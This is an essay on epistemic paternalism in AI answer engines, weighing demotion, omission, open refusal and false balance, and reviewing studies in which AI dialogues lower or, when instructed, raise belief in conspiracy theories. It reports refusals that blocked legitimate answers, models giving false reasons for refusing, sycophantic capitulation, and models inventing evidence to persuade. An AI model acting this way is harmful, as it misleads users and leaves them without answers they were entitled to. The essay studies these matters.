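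### Withholding evidence for people's own good

Epistemic paternalism means controlling what people learn, for the sake of their beliefs and without their consent. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, using the example of a trial judge. Normally, a person who has relevant evidence and can easily share it should share all of it. A judge breaks this rule by keeping hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors might give them too much weight and reach a less accurate verdict. Goldman defended some practices of this kind, but thought much depends on how powerful the controller is, how far the control extends and what rights citizens have.

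*Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* summarizes Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions for epistemic paternalism: a practice interferes with a person's inquiry, is done without consulting them, and aims to improve what they believe or know.

YouTube's demotion of flat-earth videos fits this definition fairly well. Gemini's stock reply to political questions may not, because Google may have adopted it to protect itself from controversy. A company that withholds information for its own benefit can't defend itself by arguing that paternalism is sometimes justified.

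In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Ahlstrom-Vij argues that we can't rely on ourselves to improve our own thinking. People are biased and overconfident, so those who most need help are unlikely to look for it. The search experiments by Aslett and colleagues give this some support. Searching online for information about a false article made people more likely to believe it, and they presumably thought they had checked it properly. An answer engine can't show users everything it finds, and selecting what makes their beliefs more accurate seems better than selecting by popularity.

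In the case against withholding evidence, Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that doing so in one area can distort people's reasoning in others, because people use the same evidence to think about many subjects. Suppose an engine tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism but hides the CDC's change of position to avoid confusing them. Their belief about vaccines is correct, but they will trust the CDC on other subjects as much as before, since they never learned of the change that should have made them more careful. To justify hiding it, the company would need to know how that one fact bears on everything else its users think about, and Joshi argues that paternalists rarely know that much.

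A courtroom also has protections that an answer engine lacks. A judge applies published rules, lawyers for both sides can object, and a higher court can review the decision. A mistaken filter in a popular answer engine misleads everyone who asks, whereas a judge's mistake misleads twelve jurors in one case.

Companies could answer part of this objection by consulting their users. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds on Goldman's distinction between error, which means holding false beliefs, and ignorance, which means lacking true ones. An engine that refuses more questions reduces error but increases ignorance. The paper gives each user a tolerance from 0, which prioritizes avoiding false information, to 1, which prioritizes wide coverage. A patient choosing a treatment might want a low tolerance, while a journalist investigating a rumor might want a high one.

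When Clark and colleagues examined the policies and products of OpenAI and Anthropic, they found no adequate way for users to state such preferences or to check that the model had followed them. Users were sharing homemade prompts instead. The researchers acknowledge that a model with a preference setting can start agreeing with its user as it adapts to them. A company offering the setting would have to let users choose how much risk of error to accept without letting them choose which conclusion to hear.

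### Five tests

Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions suggest two tests of whether a treatment respects autonomy. The first is whether people can tell that the engine or platform withheld something, because otherwise they can't object to the interference or look elsewhere. The second is whether they can still reach what it withheld, because the interference is less serious if they can.

Two more tests come from the idea that autonomous people assess reasons. One is whether users can see some of the reasons. The other is whether they can tell how strong the evidence is, since a list of arguments without their weight can mislead. The last test, drawn from Joshi's argument, is whether users can challenge the decision, because whoever controls the evidence may be mistaken.

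| Treatment | Can users tell? | Can they still reach the claim? | Do they get reasons? | Do they learn how strong the evidence is? | Can they challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | No | Yes, with effort | No | No | Rarely |
| Label | Yes | Yes | Only if the label explains the doubt | Partly | Sometimes |
| Removal | Often | Not on that service | Rarely | No | The author sometimes can; readers generally can't |
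| Omission | No | Only if they know to ask | No | Not for the missing claim | No |
| Hedging | Partly | Yes, if the answer states it | Only if the wording shows what is in doubt | Only if the wording matches the evidence | Partly, by asking why |
| Open refusal | Yes | Only elsewhere | No, unless it explains itself | No | Barely |
| False balance | No | Yes | Yes, for each side | No | Partly |
| Evidence-weighted answer | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can check the sources |

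Open refusal is honest in that the user knows the engine has declined and can look elsewhere. But a bare refusal doesn't show whether the claim is false, dangerous or merely awkward for the company, and the user's next step depends on which it is. An explanation solves this only if it is true, and OpenAI's models sometimes cited a text's length when length wasn't the problem.

An answer can be accurate and still omit the subject the user asked about. If a parent asks about vaccines and autism, and the engine says only that vaccines protect children against measles, the parent gets no sign that the engine dropped the subject. An omission counts as a failure only if the missing fact would change the user's conclusion.

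False balance gets a "No" in the same column because the answer presents both positions but leaves out the weight of the evidence, and a reader has no way to notice the omission. An answer with two tidy sides seems complete, so people are less likely to look further than they would be if it had an obvious gap.

Evidence-weighted answers don't fully respect users' epistemic autonomy either. An 83-word summary can't list every study it leaves out, so users can tell which position the engine rejected but not everything it considered. The sources matter too, and links alone don't explain an answer. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in answers even when they were random.

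Anyone can tell a chatbot it is wrong, but challenging an answer effectively is harder. Some models give in when a user simply contradicts them, which flatters the user without testing the objection. Even a good objection normally affects only one conversation, so the next person who asks gets the original answer. DuckDuckGo's practice of fixing answers that users flag is closer to a real appeal, although users would need to see what changed and why.

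Counting passes would be a poor way to rank the treatments, because the tests don't matter equally. The other protections do little for people who can't tell that something is missing. The tests also don't measure truth, so an engine could state its reasons openly, describe the evidence sincerely and still be wrong. Besides affecting autonomy, spreading or suppressing a claim can do the kind of harm that the error-cost calculation was meant to capture.

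### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The evidence-weighted answer respects autonomy in principle, but paternalists would doubt that it corrects false beliefs. If people who hold such beliefs ignore evidence, giving them reasons leaves them just as mistaken. Experiments have tested whether conversations with AI can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, who have a reputation for being especially hard to persuade.

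Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some participants then had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence, while others talked with it about a neutral topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

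In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. After the conversation, 27.4% of them rated the theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The drop was 12.3 points in a second experiment. Belief hadn't significantly recovered when the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

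Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarizes the expression of concern that *Science* issued about the paper in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the archive they corrected in September 2026, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. It still reports a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The point estimates above come from the original version, so they may change slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students got the same results in two independent experiments.

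### Why the conversations work

People in these conversations might have changed their minds because they deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, because the AI wore them down, or because they saw better evidence. These explanations have different implications for autonomy.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separated these explanations by removing one feature at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants.

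| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI argued without evidence, was clearly weaker than the standard one. The AI instead used stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic. However, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so telling people the AI's aim might still reduce the effect somewhat.

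A second experiment tested whether a full conversation is necessary. A conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that one message kept about 79% of the effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for answer engines, whose users often read only one reply. But the message responded to reasons that participants had just written out in detail, and someone who types "moon landing fake" into a search box gives the engine much less to respond to.

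Deference to AI doesn't seem to explain much of the effect either. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people in which the dialogues also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human.

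In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold*, Costello and colleagues found that AI conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about two events that were still developing, even without extensive corrective facts. They point out that some developing theories may describe real conspiracies, and hope that debunking would fail in those cases, at least where evidence of the conspiracy is available. Early in an event, that evidence often isn't available, so an AI could talk people out of a suspicion that is true.

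### The same method can spread false beliefs

If people respond to evidence, they might also respond to things that only look like evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

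| Model and instructions | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth gave the AI no consistent advantage. The prompts for the last three models explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. About 41% of Claude's claims in favor of the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief the most. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

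People in the first experiment rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and they also found the AI less adversarial when it promoted one. User satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that an engine respects users' judgment. A company that trained its model on such ratings could end up rewarding the more misleading answers.

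When the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and had it correct its false claims, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. A debunking conversation reduced the share of people who would post in favor of their theory by about 24 percentage points, while a promoting conversation raised it by 9 points at most. This caution about posting publicly suggests that some people kept their doubts about what the AI had told them, even when their private belief changed.

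The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds. Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model started collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. But in each of the three GPT-4o experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 5 to 12 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory. A model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive ones and leaving out the context.

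### Is accurate persuasion compatible with autonomy?

The best reason to think that an AI respects users' autonomy when it argues against their beliefs is that people changed their minds much more when it gave them evidence than when it gave them stories and sympathy, as autonomous people should. Most of the drop in belief also remained when people were told the AI's aim, which a manipulator normally has to hide.

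The experiments on promoting conspiracies make this harder to accept. The participants who came to believe false theories were also responding to apparent evidence, and being persuaded of something false may have felt much like being persuaded of something true. Whether someone ended up with a true belief depended on instructions they never saw. If people can't tell good evidence from invented evidence during a conversation, whoever wrote the instructions did much of the judging for them.

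The number of claims an engine makes is also a concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the number of checkable claims it can make in a conversation. When the researchers limited how much the AI could say, its advantage disappeared. In *Just the Facts*, the standard conversation contained about 26 factual claims, more than a user is likely to check while chatting. The brief version contained about 18 and seemed to work just as well, so an engine meant to inform people has no obvious need to make so many claims.

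A person can try to change someone's mind and still respect their autonomy, as friends and teachers do. It helps if the speaker is open about the aim and the listener can check the main reasons afterwards. Even accurate arguments can fall short of this if the speaker leaves out the best opposing evidence, because the listener then can't judge how strong the case is. The most useful result for answer engines is that the version that told the AI to inform rather than persuade lowered belief about as much as the standard version, so an engine may not need to try to persuade anyone. OpenAI already tells its models not to try to persuade users, and Anthropic wants Claude to protect users' ability to reach their own conclusions.

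The participants had also agreed to discuss their theory with an AI at some length, unlike someone who asks an engine for the date of the moon landing. Giving that person a rebuttal of a theory they never mentioned would be closer to the paternalism that Joshi criticizes, and it might introduce the theory to people who hadn't heard of it.

### When one engine answers everyone

A change to the instructions of a popular answer engine could shift the beliefs of many millions of people overnight, in either direction, while a friend who argues well can change a few minds. Even if a company means well, its errors would be unusually hard to correct, because so many people would make the same mistake at once.

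Suppose 1,000 people ask a question, and every source has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they all use one engine that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are mistaken. If they divide evenly among ten independent sources, that chance falls to 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The expected number of mistaken people is 100 either way, but with ten sources somebody almost always has the right answer and can argue with the others. The difference is smaller in practice because real engines give varying answers and real websites copy each other.

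Engines could also narrow what people know without making any mistakes. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers. They measure it by listing the valid answers to a question, asking a model that question repeatedly, and counting how many of the listed answers appear.

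For example, the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers has at least 200 known proofs, but leading models asked for a proof ten times gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Explicitly asking for alternatives produced more answers, but a substantial gap remained.

A student who gets Euclid's proof has no reason to complain, since it is correct and famously elegant. The loss appears only across many students. A class with several teachers and textbooks might know a dozen proofs between them, including some techniques that would be useful for other problems. If the students all ask the same engine, they may learn only Euclid's proof and miss those techniques.

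A fair reply is that people lose nothing by sharing accurate beliefs. A town where every parent knows that vaccines don't cause autism is better off than one where parents disagree about it. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often useful, and their measure counts only valid answers, so an engine doesn't score worse for leaving out a false claim.

This reply works for settled facts, but it is weaker for the other kinds of minority claim. If everyone who asked about galaxies heard only about dark matter, fewer students might test modified gravity, and astronomers would have fewer chances to find out if the majority was wrong. On values questions, an engine that leads everyone to the same view on zoos hasn't made anyone more accurate. Even for settled facts, people who share a conclusion can still benefit from knowing different reasons for it, because one person may spot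 a weakness that another would miss.

It is unclear how much narrowing has happened. Lists of links were never very diverse in practice, since most people read only the first few, and Kirsten's earlier comparison of search systems found that AI answers covered nearly as many ideas as Google's results. These studies also measure what engines offer, not what people come to believe. Measuring the effect on beliefs would take surveys that follow users for several years alongside similar people who don't use answer engines, who are becoming harder to find.
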